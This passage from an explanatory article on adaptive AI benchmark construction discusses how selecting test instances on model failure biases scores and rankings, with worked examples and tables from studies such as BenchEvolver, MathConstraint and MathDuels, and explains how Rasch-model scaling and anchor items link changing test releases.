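| 30% | 0.70 | 0.21 | 6% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 43% |

The best pass rate for training need not be exactly 50%. Wolf and colleagues aim for 12.5% to 37.5%, based on earlier work on software bugs.

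Test builders more often reward failure, as *BenchEvolver* and the admission rule of Pati and colleagues do, because they want a test that will last. An instance that the best model passes half the time today may be too easy in a few months. Neither reward replaces the validity checks, since rewarding failure favours impossible instances and *p*(1 − *p*) can favour ambiguous ones.

An instance that the solver never passes is as useless for measuring it as one that it always passes. In the Rasch model, a statistical model of ability explained in a later section, *p*(1 − *p*) is also how much information one attempt gives about the solver's ability. This is why *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes a test builder that aims for a pass rate near 50% instead of as many failures as possible. The builder makes simple requests harder by combining them with "difficulty-increasing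 skills", and writes new instances only when the existing ones are too easy or too hard for the model being tested.

A test for many models needs a range of difficulties, because no instance has a pass rate of 50% for all of them. Even for a single model, Levitt calculates that attempts at the 50% point locate that point best, but attempts around the 16% and 84% points are a better compromise if the researcher also wants to know how steeply performance falls. A builder could run BeTaL or a weighted staircase at several targets and combine the results. If the test has to last, most instances can be ones that the strongest current model passes 10–40% of the time, which is often enough to show that they are solvable and leaves later models room to improve.

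## What selecting on failure does to scores and rankings

When a loop keeps instances because a solver failed them, that solver will score low on the finished test. Usually the instances really are harder, though a few may be faulty despite the checks. The solver may also have been unlucky on the attempts used for selection, or the instances may expose weaknesses that other models don't share. If the new instances need different skills from the ones they replaced, the ranking of models can change even without bad luck or bias. Each of these effects needs a different remedy.

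### Chance

Suppose a solver would pass each of 1,000 instances 70% of the time. The loop makes four attempts at each instance and keeps those with at most two passes. The chances of zero, one and two passes are 0.8%, 7.6% and 26.5%, so the loop keeps about 348 instances. On the attempts used for selection, the pass rate for these instances is

(1 × 0.0756 + 2 × 0.2646) / (4 × 0.3483) = 43%.

The 348 instances are no harder than the rest, so the score on new attempts is 70%. The apparent 27-point drop is due entirely to chance.

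Discarding the attempts used for selection and scoring the kept instances on new ones corrects the score. In this example, that takes about 1,400 attempts on top of the original 4,000. It doesn't remove the instances that were kept by luck, which here is all of them. Making more attempts before selecting would let fewer of them through. With 16 attempts per instance and the same cut-off of half, the loop would keep only 7% of these instances instead of 35%.

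Luck matters less when the instances differ in difficulty. If the solver passes half of them 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the four-attempt rule keeps only 5% of the easy ones but 92% of the hard ones. The kept instances have a pass rate of 27% on the selection attempts and 33% on new attempts. Publishing both figures is useful because a large gap between them means the loop selected mostly on luck.

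*MATH-Beyond* (2025) nearly eliminates luck by giving small open models 1,024 attempts at each mathematics problem and looking for problems that a model never solves. A problem with a true pass rate of 1% has only about one chance in 30,000 of being selected this way, although one with a pass rate of 0.1% would still be selected 36% of the time. Few builders could afford to do this with a frontier model.

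Selecting the top model on a leaderboard has the opposite effect to selecting failed instances. That model is usually good but also a little lucky, so its score is too high. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate by how much. They repeatedly draw a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, rerank the models on it, and record how far the top model's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full set. They then scale the result down, because the smaller samples are noisier than the full set.

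On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, this method estimates that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% is about 0.9 points too high. That is a large error for a leaderboard, because seven of the 13 records set there in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that. As a check, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The top model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it.

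The overstatement is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so it is larger on a loop's short test, though having fewer models on the leaderboard reduces it. The correction accounts only for choosing among models. If the builder also chose instances because the solver failed them, the solver still needs new attempts at them.

### Bias against the solver

Retesting a solver on the problems it failed doesn't remove the selection bias when the solver fails the same way every time. If a solver consistently misreads one kind of notation, a loop that keeps its failures will collect problems that use that notation. The solver will fail them again when retested, while an equally able model that reads the notation correctly will pass.

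#### The evidence from older models

A large study of this bias predates current loops. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, took four existing tests, two of natural language inference and two of commonsense reasoning, and filtered each with 18 different language models in turn. They call the model that does the filtering the adversary. For each adversary, the procedure was as follows:

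1. They trained the adversary briefly on the task and used it to turn every question into a list of numbers.
2. They trained many simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a random part of the training data.
3. They removed the test questions that most of the classifiers answered correctly, and repeated the process until few questions were left to remove.
4. They scored all 18 models on the remaining questions, using copies that they had trained separately from the adversaries.

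The questions left by stronger adversaries were harder for almost every model. On MNLI, one of the inference tests, most models scored 80–90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% on the questions left by the strongest adversary, where guessing gives about 33%.

The ranking of the models depended on which adversary filtered the questions. Some of this instability is probably noise, as Phang and colleagues point out, since models that all score between 35% and 45% can change places over just a few questions. But noise doesn't easily explain why a model usually fell several places when it faced questions filtered by an adversary built on the same base model. No model rose in this situation, and the only ones that didn't fall were the weakest, which had no room to. The scored copies were trained separately, so the drop came from questions that were unfair to the whole family of models built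 on that base, not from bad luck on particular attempts.

The study found similar signs in tests that people had written to fool a model. RoBERTa-Large was the target in the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, the crowdworker contest that inspired the loop. Most models scored near chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance. This evidence is weaker because only two of the models in the study had been targets.

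The filter also favoured questions on which the original human annotators disagreed. Some of these are hard, but others are ambiguous or mislabelled, so faulty questions collect among the failures.

The models in this study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and each was trained for a single task. The effect's size may be quite different for current models, but its cause is still present in a loop. *BenchEvolver* goes further than filtering, since its prompt gives the generator a list of the solvers' reasoning errors "to exploit". The study also shows that a held-out model should come from a different family than the solvers. A newer version of a solver is a poor check because it may share the solver's weaknesses.

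#### Pooling several solvers

Phang and colleagues suggested combining several adversaries, and *ARENABENCHER* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) does something similar. It starts from an existing test and a pool of six small open models. For each question, GPT-4o describes the skill being tested, writes five variants and checks their answers. Three of the six models, chosen at random but used equally often overall, then attempt the variants. The system keeps the variants on which the models do worst on average and shows them to GPT-4o as examples for the next round. After three rounds, the hardest variant replaces the original question.

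The researchers compared pooled feedback from three models with feedback from one model chosen at random for each question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the average accuracy of the six models fell by 24 points with one model's feedback and 33 points with three. All six models did worse with pooled feedback on GSM8K, a commonsense reasoning test and a test of resistance to harmful requests. This fits the idea that pooling finds weaknesses the models share, while a single solver's failures are partly specific to that model.

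However, all six models took turns as solvers, so the experiment can't show whether the new questions are also harder for a model outside the pool. The largest of the six has seven billion parameters, and three are versions of Llama 3.2, so other models may not have the weaknesses these six have in common.

#### Tracking held-out models

AutoBenchmark, an October 2026 system distinct from the older AutoBencher, includes the held-out models that ArenaBencher lacks. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI research agent, Muse Spark 1.1, build tests for other research agents and revise each test over ten iterations. The solvers were Muse Spark and the smaller Muse-Glimmer-30B. A Nemotron model from Nvidia also attempted every version, but the agent writing the tests did not receive its results. The system chose the version with the lowest Muse Spark score among those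 that passed a quality review, and Claude Opus 5 attempted only that version.

In one of the tests, Rebuttal Bench, models judge whether a scientific paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism. The researchers ran the loop with a one-sentence brief and again with a detailed brief and source material. The table gives the scores out of 100 on the chosen versions.

| Model | Part in the loop | One-sentence brief | Detailed brief |
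|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | generator and solver | 84.4 | 43.5 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | solver | 83.7 | 51.2 |
| Nemotron | held out | 81.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | held out | 83.1 | 65.9 |

Nemotron scored about 42 points lower with the detailed brief than with the short one, and Muse Spark scored 41 points lower. If the loop had mainly found weaknesses peculiar to the Muse models, Nemotron's score should have dropped less than Muse Spark's. The result was similar on a test of repairing faulty training code, where Muse Spark scored 24 points lower and Nemotron 35 points lower on the version built with human guidance during the loop than on the version built without it. Opus dropped by only 17 points on Rebuttal Bench. It may be a stronger model, or some of the difficulty may be specific to the other models, and these scores are consistent with both explanations.

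The scores are also imprecise, because each test has ten tasks and each model attempted each task once. This makes Muse Spark's score the least trustworthy, because the system chose the version of the test on which Muse Spark scored lowest. If ten versions were equally hard and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the lowest score would be about 15 points too low on average. Nemotron's score is the best evidence that the test became harder, because the system did not use it to choose the version. However, Muse Spark also graded the answers and judged the quality of the tasks, which makes every score in the table less reliable.

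#### Measuring the bias directly

A builder who can afford to run the loop twice can measure the bias with a crossover. One run uses model A as the solver, the other uses model B, and both models then take both finished tests. Suppose the results are these:

| | Test built against A | Test built against B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% |
| Model B | 55% | 45% |

Each model scores 10 points lower on the test built against it. If one test were harder, both models would score lower on it, and if one model were better, it would score higher on both tests. The average of the two differences, 10 points here, estimates the bias separately from test difficulty and model ability. Averaging four or five models per side would make the estimate more reliable.

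### A change in what is tested

An evolved problem can be fair to every model and still test a different skill from its seed. One seed problem in *BenchEvolver*, called Uniqueness, gives a list of numbers and asks for the largest value that appears only once. A single count of how often each value appears is enough to solve it. The first evolved version asks the same question about up to 500,000 stretches of the list, and the second asks it about paths through a tree. These versions mainly test whether the model knows data structures that can answer many queries quickly. A model that knows them well could rank low on the seeds and high on the evolved problems without either ranking being wrong.

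#### The hard split of BenchEvolver

*BenchEvolver* reports the scores of eight models on 43 hard seed problems from LiveCodeBench and on the 55 problems evolved from them. The last column gives the scores on LiveCodeBench-Plus, the published test of 91 problems. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Seeds | Evolved | Drop | LiveCodeBench-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.1 | 62.3 | 34.8 | 62.6 |
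| Gemini-3.1-Pro (generator and solver) | 96.5 | 56.8 | 39.7 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (solver) | 94.8 | 49.7 | 45.1 | 54.1 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 87.8 | 50.5 | 37.3 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.7 | 23.2 | 60.5 | 27.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 82.0 | 43.2 | 38.8 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.7 | 21.7 | 58.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 74.4 | 58.6 | 15.8 | 47.5 |
| Average | 87.0 | 45.7 | 41.3 | |

The average score fell by 41 points from the seed problems to the evolved ones. Qwen-3.7-Max rose from last place to second, and the rank correlation between the two sets was only about 0.45.

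*BenchEvolver*'s choice of problems could exaggerate the drop in scores for its two solvers, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. The loop started from seed problems they could solve, which raises their seed scores, and kept evolved problems they often failed, which lowers their later scores. Other GPT and Gemini models may be affected too, since they may share some of the solvers' strengths and weaknesses. Qwen had no such advantage on the seeds, which may explain part of its low starting score.

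The solvers may also have been unlucky on the evolved problems. *BenchEvolver* gave each solver four attempts during selection and reports scores from four attempts per model, but does not say whether these were new attempts. If it reused the selection attempts, the scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro are too low.

Neither effect can account for most of the drop. The loop did not use the other six models' results on the hard split, yet their scores fell by an average of 40.9 points, compared with 42.4 for the two solvers. The largest drop was for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose developer had no model in the panel. The evolved problems are therefore much harder for models in general, which agrees with human experts' ratings.

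Timeouts may be a simpler explanation for part of DeepSeek's drop. *BenchEvolver* cut off every call to a model after 600 seconds. In experiments by Pati and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took an average of 243 seconds per answer on the easy release and 779 on the main one, so in *BenchEvolver* it could have run out of time more often as the programming problems became harder. Pati and colleagues used different problems and services, so this is only a possibility. It also doesn't explain Qwen, whose earlier model Qwen3.6-Plus was even slower.

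Qwen accounts for nearly all of the change in ranking. The rank correlation for the other seven models is 0.93. Qwen's rise doesn't recur elsewhere. On the medium split, where the average fell from 96.5% to 69.6%, it went from fourth to joint fifth, and it came fifth on LiveCodeBench-Plus. With 55 evolved problems, each score has a standard error of three to seven points, depending on how similar a model's attempts at the same problem are, so Qwen's second place is not clearly different from first or third. Its unusually small drop is harder to attribute to noise, and the published results don't show whether it comes from greater skill with advanced algorithms or from the choice of seeds.

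*BenchEvolver* left Claude models out of the panel because they did slightly worse on the seeds and the loop might have targeted failures specific to them. The loop could also have targeted failures specific to the GPT and Gemini models in the panel. The published table has no Claude model either, although one would have been a useful held-out check.

LiveCodeBench-Plus also excludes evolved problems that the eight models together pass less than 5% or more than 75% of the time, so all eight helped determine what is in the test and none is fully held out. Luck should have little effect at this stage, because the pooled rate comes from 32 attempts per problem. But a ninth model, unlike the eight in the table, would have had no part in selecting the problems.

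#### The two releases of MathConstraint

The ranking changed much less between Pati and colleagues' easy release and their main one. The average score of the ten strongest models without tools fell from 80.5% to 42.0%, about as much as in *BenchEvolver*, but the rank correlation over all twelve models was about 0.83. GPT-5.5 came first on both releases. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from second to fifth, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B rose from eleventh to joint sixth.

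Claude Sonnet 4.6, run without a reasoning budget, dropped the most, from 75.2% to 18.5%. With tools, it came fourth on the main release, so its low score is specific to one way of running it.

The mix of problems also changed. Of the main release's 329 instances, 139 belong to 18 problem types that the easy release lacks. Problems that ask for a graph with certain properties made up 59% of the easy release but only 31% of the main one. On the main release, the twelve models averaged 61.1% on these graph problems and 29.0% on the rest. With the easy release's proportions, their overall average would have been about 48% instead of 39%. Roughly nine points of the 36-point drop in the twelve-model average therefore come from the change in proportions. A builder who wants to compare releases can correct for this by fixing the share of each type in advance, or by publishing a reweighted average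 alongside the raw one.

#### Admitting instances that some frontier model fails

Pati and colleagues admit an instance only if at least one of six frontier models fails it. They defend this rule as common sense, because a new release that all six models could already solve would not distinguish between them.

The rule removes only the instances that all six models pass, so each model loses the same number of passes. If the published scores come from the same attempts as the selection, the rule can't change the order of the six models. It only widens the gaps between their scores, by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of candidates removed. For example, removing 20% of the candidates turns an eight-point gap into a ten-point gap.

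This protection doesn't cover models outside the six. An outside model may have failed some of the removed instances, so it loses fewer passes and can overtake one of the six. In an extreme case, seven models each have an independent 90% chance of passing any candidate, and six of them do the filtering. On the admitted instances, the six would score 79% and the seventh would still score 90%. If they all attempted those instances again, all seven would score 90%.

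Pati and colleagues ran each model once per instance, so the published scores probably include the same attempts that were used to admit instances. They concede that a model evaluated after the release "stands in a slightly different relationship to the benchmark". The effect is probably much smaller than in the example, because six models seldom all pass a hard candidate. The scores show no obvious sign of it either. From the easy release to the main one, the six filtering models fell by an average of 37.9 points and the four other strong models by 39.7. This is a rough check, since the two groups also differ in ability and settings.

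GPT-5.5 solved 66.9% of the problems left after the rule removed those that all six models solved, so its score is not an estimate of how many problems of this kind it can solve in general.

### The case for selecting on failure

Selection on failure is still useful despite these effects. Removing instances that every model passes saves money and loses no information about how the models rank. On MathConstraint's easy release, the ten strongest models were within 15 points of each other, with a standard error of about 2.5 points on each score. On the main release they spanned 48 points, with a similar standard error. Someone choosing between these models learns much more from the main release, even if its absolute scores are hard to interpret.

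A harder test doesn't always separate models better. Liu and colleagues set out to improve separability, which they measure as the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean. With pooled feedback, it instead fell on all three of their tests, from 15.2 to 12.2 points on GSM8K, from 17.1 to 14.5 on harmful requests and from 8.5 to 7.2 on commonsense reasoning. They attribute the drop to scores being compressed as the questions became harder.

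They also measure fairness by how evenly the failures are spread over the models. Under their definitions, fairness is exactly 100 minus separability, so one can improve only if the other gets worse. Because a real difference in ability between two models counts as unfairness, the measure can't show whether a test is biased against its solvers. Showing that requires held-out models or a crossover.

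*Make Benchmarks Live Again*, presented at ICML 2026, explicitly aims to separate models by score. Its system, SEB, has several cooperating agents rewrite a saturated test while keeping its subject and list of skills. The paper argues that making tasks harder is not a sound remedy in itself, because the harder tasks may measure abilities that the test was never meant to cover. SEB instead looks for patterns that can lie behind a correct answer, such as biases, fragile reasoning and shortcuts, and combines them with new ways of testing the same skills. The researchers applied it to the AIME 2025 mathematics problems and to HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The new versions spread out the top scores and separated weak, medium and premium models more clearly.

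Separating models is a better goal than producing low scores, but it risks circular reasoning. If a builder keeps the problems that expensive models pass and cheap models fail, the finished test will rank expensive models higher whether or not they are better at the skill being tested. The builder should therefore choose the problems with one group of models and use a different group to show that the problems separate models.

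### What a published result should disclose

Readers can judge these effects only if the builder publishes enough about how the loop selected its instances. The most useful items are:

- **The selection rule and the models behind it.** This includes the exact version and settings of every solver, and of the generator if it also appears in the results. Pati and colleagues do this well, naming their six filtering models and promising to document any change in later releases.
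- **The number of candidates at each stage.** For a rule like theirs, a reader can then undo the filter. If all six models passed a share *a* of the candidates and one of the six scores *s* on the rest, its score on all candidates is *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*. With *a* at 25%, GPT-5.5's 66.9% would become 75% and Sonnet's 18.5% would become 39%.
- **Whether the scores come from new attempts.** If they do, the pass rates on the selection attempts should appear next to them. If they don't, the solvers' scores need a warning.
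- **Scores for held-out models.** At least one should come from a developer whose models played no part in the loop. The drop in score should appear separately for the solvers, their close relatives and the other models.
- **Scores on the old test, and the mix of skills in both.** The same models should take both tests with the same settings and time limits, so that readers can see changes in the ranking and calculate how much of the drop comes from a different mix.
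- **Every model's result on every instance.** Readers can then recalculate the ranking without the instances that a particular model's failures let in. *MATH-Beyond* offers a simple version of this by publishing two sets. At least one model failed each of the 181 problems in the larger set, but only 41 defeated every model, so most of the failures were specific to some of the models.

Comparisons between solvers and held-out models can mislead because the two groups may differ in ability. An appendix to *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, examines whether the models that filtered its questions gained an advantage. It compares models from the filtering families with three from other families, and attributes the large difference to the strength of the Claude and GPT models in the first group. That explanation may be right, but the comparison can't establish it. The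 appendix also checks whether a model that both filtered the questions and took the finished test scores higher than others in its family. Comparing models within a family reduces the difference in ability, but the study by Phang and colleagues suggests that close relatives can share the bias. The most informative comparison is between the solver and an unrelated model that scored about the same before the loop began.

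## Estimating ability from a test that changes

When a loop adapts difficulty to the solver, a weak model and a strong one can finish with the same pass rate, so the pass rate stops measuring ability. Comparing the models by the difficulty they reached requires a difficulty scale that means the same for both. The effort an exact solver needs is one such scale, but it poorly predicts how hard a problem is for a model. A method from educational testing derives the scale from the test results.

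### The Rasch model

The Rasch model is a formula that gives each test-taker an ability θ and each instance a difficulty *b*, in the same units. The chance of a pass depends only on the difference between them:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*))).

A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty solves it half the time. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time, and at three units above, 95% of the time.

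Suppose a loop ends with model A passing half of its instances at *b* = 0 and model B passing half of its instances at *b* = 2. Their pass rates are the same, but their abilities are 0 and 2. On a shared instance with *b* = 1, A would pass 27% of the time and B 73%.

If the difficulties are known, the estimate of θ is the value at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. A model that passes 20 out of 40 instances has an estimated ability of 0 if all 40 have *b* = 0. If half have *b* = 0 and half have *b* = 2, the estimate is 1, because the expected number of passes at that ability is 20 × 0.73 + 20 × 0.27 = 20.

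The standard error of the estimate is 1/√(Σ *p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the solver's chance of passing each instance. A hundred attempts at a pass rate of 50% give a standard error of 0.20 units, and a hundred at 95% give 0.46. A loop that keeps its instances near the solver's level therefore needs about a fifth as many attempts as a saturated test to reach the same precision.

Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero. Researchers have to choose one, for example by setting one model's ability to 0. If they analyse two releases of a test separately, the two scales will generally have different zeros.

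#### How selection distorts the scale

In the earlier example of selection by chance, the solver's true pass rate on the kept instances was 70%, but it passed only 43% of the attempts used to select them. If the solver's ability is 0, the true difficulty is −0.85, but the estimate from the selection attempts is 0.28, which is about 1.1 units too high.

The error carries over to the next model tested. An equally able held-out model will pass 70% of these instances, and its estimated ability will be 1.1 instead of 0. If that model then becomes the solver for the next release, and the builder again uses the selection attempts, the new difficulties will be more than two units too high. The scale would show progress even if no model had improved. Estimating difficulty from fresh attempts prevents this error.

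### MathDuels

Usually neither the models' abilities nor the problems' difficulties are known. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates both together. Each of 19 entries, some of them the same model at high and low reasoning effort, writes 30 mathematics problems and attempts the problems written by the others. To write a problem, a model first writes itself a prompt, then writes a problem from it, and then makes the problem harder. Whenever a solver's answer differs from that of the model that wrote the problem, GPT-5.4 checks whether the problem is sound and which answer is right. It rejected 11 of the 570 problems, leaving 559 problems and 10,062 attempts.

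A program then looks for the abilities and difficulties that make these results most probable. A problem that strong models fail gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such problems gets a high ability. A problem that every model solves could have any low difficulty, however extreme, so the program subtracts a small penalty that grows with the square of each difficulty.

Xu and colleagues set one model, Grok-4.1-fast at high effort, at 1500 points and convert one Rasch unit into about 174 points, as in chess ratings. GPT-5.4 is the top solver at 2268 points, ahead of Gemini-3.1-Pro at 2214. The 54-point gap is about 0.3 Rasch units, so Gemini would solve about 42% of problems that GPT-5.4 solves half the time.

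The method has two advantages for a loop. It keeps every valid problem, including those that every model solved, which avoids the selection error described above. The Rasch model also corrects for the slightly different tests that result from each model skipping its own problems. Gemini wrote the hardest problems, with an average solve rate of 62.9%, so skipping them would give it an advantage without this correction.

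The overall ranking is harder to interpret. It gives equal weight to solving problems and to writing hard ones, which puts Gemini ahead of GPT-5.4. But about 39% of the valid problems were solved by every solver. The results show only that these problems are easy, and the penalty largely determines how easy they are estimated to be, so the models' ratings as problem writers depend partly on how the penalty is set. The solver ratings alone are a better measure of how well models solve problems.

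The check on the verifier, GPT-5.4, is also weaker than it looks, which matters because GPT-5.4 is one of the contestants. Gemini-3.1-Pro agreed with GPT-5.4 on whether to exclude a problem in 97.5% of 414 cases. But GPT-5.4 excluded only about 2% of problems in the main run, and two verifiers that each excluded a random 2% would agree about 96% of the time.

New models seem to make the test harder. At least one of the three best earlier solvers failed on 27.6% of the problems by the two newest entrants, compared with 8.0% of the problems by the other models. But to keep all the models on one scale, a twentieth entrant would have to attempt 559 problems and the other 19 would each have to attempt its 30, for a total of more than 1,100 attempts. The older models also have to remain available, including the one that fixes the scale.

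### Calibrated question banks and new instances

Computerized adaptive testing avoids much of this work by estimating the difficulties once and then holding them fixed. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* calibrated six existing benchmarks with the results of 102 models. It also gives each question a discrimination *a*, and replaces θ − *b* in the formula with *a*(θ − *b*). A high *a* means the chance of a pass rises steeply with ability. The next question is always the one with the largest *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), so at the 50% point, a question with *a* = 2 is 16 times as informative as one with *a* = 0.5.

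The researchers tested the method on successive training checkpoints of six models. They used the result on one benchmark to predict each checkpoint's rank on another benchmark of the same skill. The table gives the average error in ranks.

| Questions and score | 10 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
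| Selected questions, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Much of the improvement comes from replacing accuracy with an ability estimate, even when the questions are chosen at random. Selecting the questions mainly makes the result steadier from one checkpoint to the next. The largest of the six models has 65 billion parameters and all six had only been pretrained, so the gain may be larger or smaller for frontier models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the same procedure for safety tests.

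Several models must attempt a newly generated instance before we can estimate its difficulty or its discrimination, which is how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Discrimination also provides evidence of whether an instance is sound. Many mislabelled questions have low discrimination because strong models fail them as often as weak ones do. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while the adaptive method's selection contained 0.01.

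*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* shows how to place new instances on an existing scale. Its generator looks for instances that the target model passes about half the time. The model's ability then roughly equals their difficulty, but both values are still unknown. A fixed panel of nine other models therefore attempts each instance, 40 times per model in the published set-up, and the panel's results and known abilities determine the instance's difficulty. Since the difficulty comes from the panel, luck in the target's attempts doesn't distort it.

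The panel works best when some of its members are close to the target in ability. Suppose the target is three units above the strongest member. On an instance at the target's level, that member would pass about two of its 40 attempts, and the difficulty estimate would have a standard error of about 0.7 units, compared with 0.3 if it passed half. The other members would add little information. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* acknowledges a similar problem: questions that none of its 102 models answered correctly get effectively the same maximum difficulty. A test of the strongest model is therefore least precise at the top of its scale, and the builder should recalibrate it when other models reach that model's level.

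### Linking one version to the next

When a new release replaces most of the instances, anchor instances can put it on the old scale. The builder estimates the anchors' difficulties separately in each release and compares them. Here is an invented example:

| Anchor | *b* in release 1 | *b* in release 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
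| 4 | 0.8 | −2.2 | 3.0 |

The difficulties of the first three anchors are all about 1.1 units lower on the release 2 scale than on the release 1 scale, so a model with an ability of 0.9 in release 2 has an ability of 2.0 on the release 1 scale. The fourth anchor's difficulty fell much further, perhaps because it leaked into the newer models' training data. Including it would raise the average difference to about 1.6 and make every model in release 2 look half a unit better than it is.

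*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a more careful version. Before linking, it drops anchors whose estimates did not settle. It then compares the remaining anchors' whole curves of pass probability against ability, giving more weight to anchors with more responses. It repeats the link for many plausible sets of difficulties, so that the final ability estimates include the uncertainty of the link. The method allows individual anchors to change in difficulty, as long as the changes cancel out over the whole set.

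*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) applies the idea to a public leaderboard that replaced its questions with harder ones. It points out that some Big Bench tasks appear in both versions of the leaderboard, so an analyst could require them to have the same difficulty in each.

#### How many anchors

The number of anchors needed depends on how precisely the builder measures each one's difficulty. Suppose that in each release nine models make four attempts at every anchor, and the average value of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.15. Each anchor's estimated difficulty then has a standard error of 0.43 units in each release, and the difference between releases has a standard error of 0.61. The true difficulty of some anchors will also have changed relative to the rest. If these changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, ten anchors give the link a standard error of 0.25 units,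 and 40 anchors reduce it to 0.12. An error of 0.25 units shifts the expected success rate by about six percentage points for an instance near the 50% level.

The anchor problems should cover the range of abilities of the models tested on both releases. If the new models pass each one 95% of the time, each attempt gives only about a fifth as much information as it would at 50%, and the link has to rely on the weaker models. Linking every release directly to the first keeps errors from accumulating. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.25, a chain of four has a standard error of 0.5.

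#### Using models as the link

The builder can give both releases to the same models instead of repeating instances. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) does this within a single benchmark that is too large to calibrate at once. It splits the questions into subsets, calibrates each separately, and uses the models to align the scales, since every model answered every question. It is seldom practical to have human test takers do the same. The models that link the releases must stay available and unchanged, so those with downloadable weights are the safest choice.

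Testing a handful of models on both versions of a test is not enough to check the link between them. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined two versions of a measure by the evaluation organisation METR. The measure estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. Seven models had results on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new results against the old was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A slope of 1 would mean that results on one version were a fixed multiple of results on the other. Because the slope was 1.21, a doubling on the old version corresponds to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so a trend line that joins the two would show a false acceleration.

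Costa's second comparison shows that the choice of scale matters. For six models with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 on the Rasch model's scale but 1.31 for the raw percentages. The same results look like a simple shift on the Rasch scale but a change of scale in the raw percentages. With so few models, neither comparison could reliably detect a departure of less than about 25% from a slope of 1. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take 23 to 31 models with scores on both tests, or fewer if the builder chose models spread over the whole range of scores.

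#### Leaks

Anchors are more likely to leak than other instances because they stay the same while every new model attempts them. Keeping them out of the published set helps, but a company that runs its own model can still see the prompts. Replacing some anchors with newer instances at each release is therefore sensible.

If a program generates the instances, it can also make a twin of each anchor, with the same settings but different numbers. A model that does much better on the anchors than on their twins has probably seen the anchors before. The twins could also link the versions of the test, but the builder would need more of them because two instances with the same settings can differ in difficulty.

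### When one scale is not enough

The Rasch model assumes that a harder instance is harder for everyone by the same amount. If the harder instances require another skill, that assumption fails, and no single difficulty describes them. In the hard split of *BenchEvolver*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro drops by the equivalent of 2.8 Rasch units from the seed problems to the evolved ones, while Qwen-3.7-Max drops by only 0.7. An analyst could still fit one scale to these results, but the estimated abilities would depend on how many seed and evolved problems the test contained.

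A simple check is to calculate this shift for every model that took both sets. If the shifts vary by more than chance would explain, the builder should estimate a separate ability for each skill. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* found that a single scale for all six benchmarks worked worse than one scale per benchmark. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* also keeps its four categories apart, so it never combines a model's refusal of harmful requests and its ability to follow instructions in one estimate.

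Two tests may rank the same models differently because some models have had more practice with one kind of task, rather than because the tests measure different skills. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares rankings on two sets of mathematics word problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings differed at first, but became much more alike after every model had adapted to each task through reinforcement learning. An older test may therefore favour models that have practised its format, and a new release may change the ranking by removing that advantage. Outsiders usually can't retrain closed models to check for this, but they can give every model the same few worked examples before both tests, which is an easier but weaker check.

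### What the theory of dynamic benchmarks proves

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) is the main mathematical study of repeated test-building, and it covers the human contests from which the loop developed. In its setup, researchers train a model on the current data, people find questions the model gets wrong, and these go into the data for the next model. The final prediction is a majority vote of all the models.

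With perfect training, three rounds would be enough. Each new model would answer every question in its data correctly, including those that earlier models got wrong. No two models would get the same question wrong, so at least two of any three would be right on every question.

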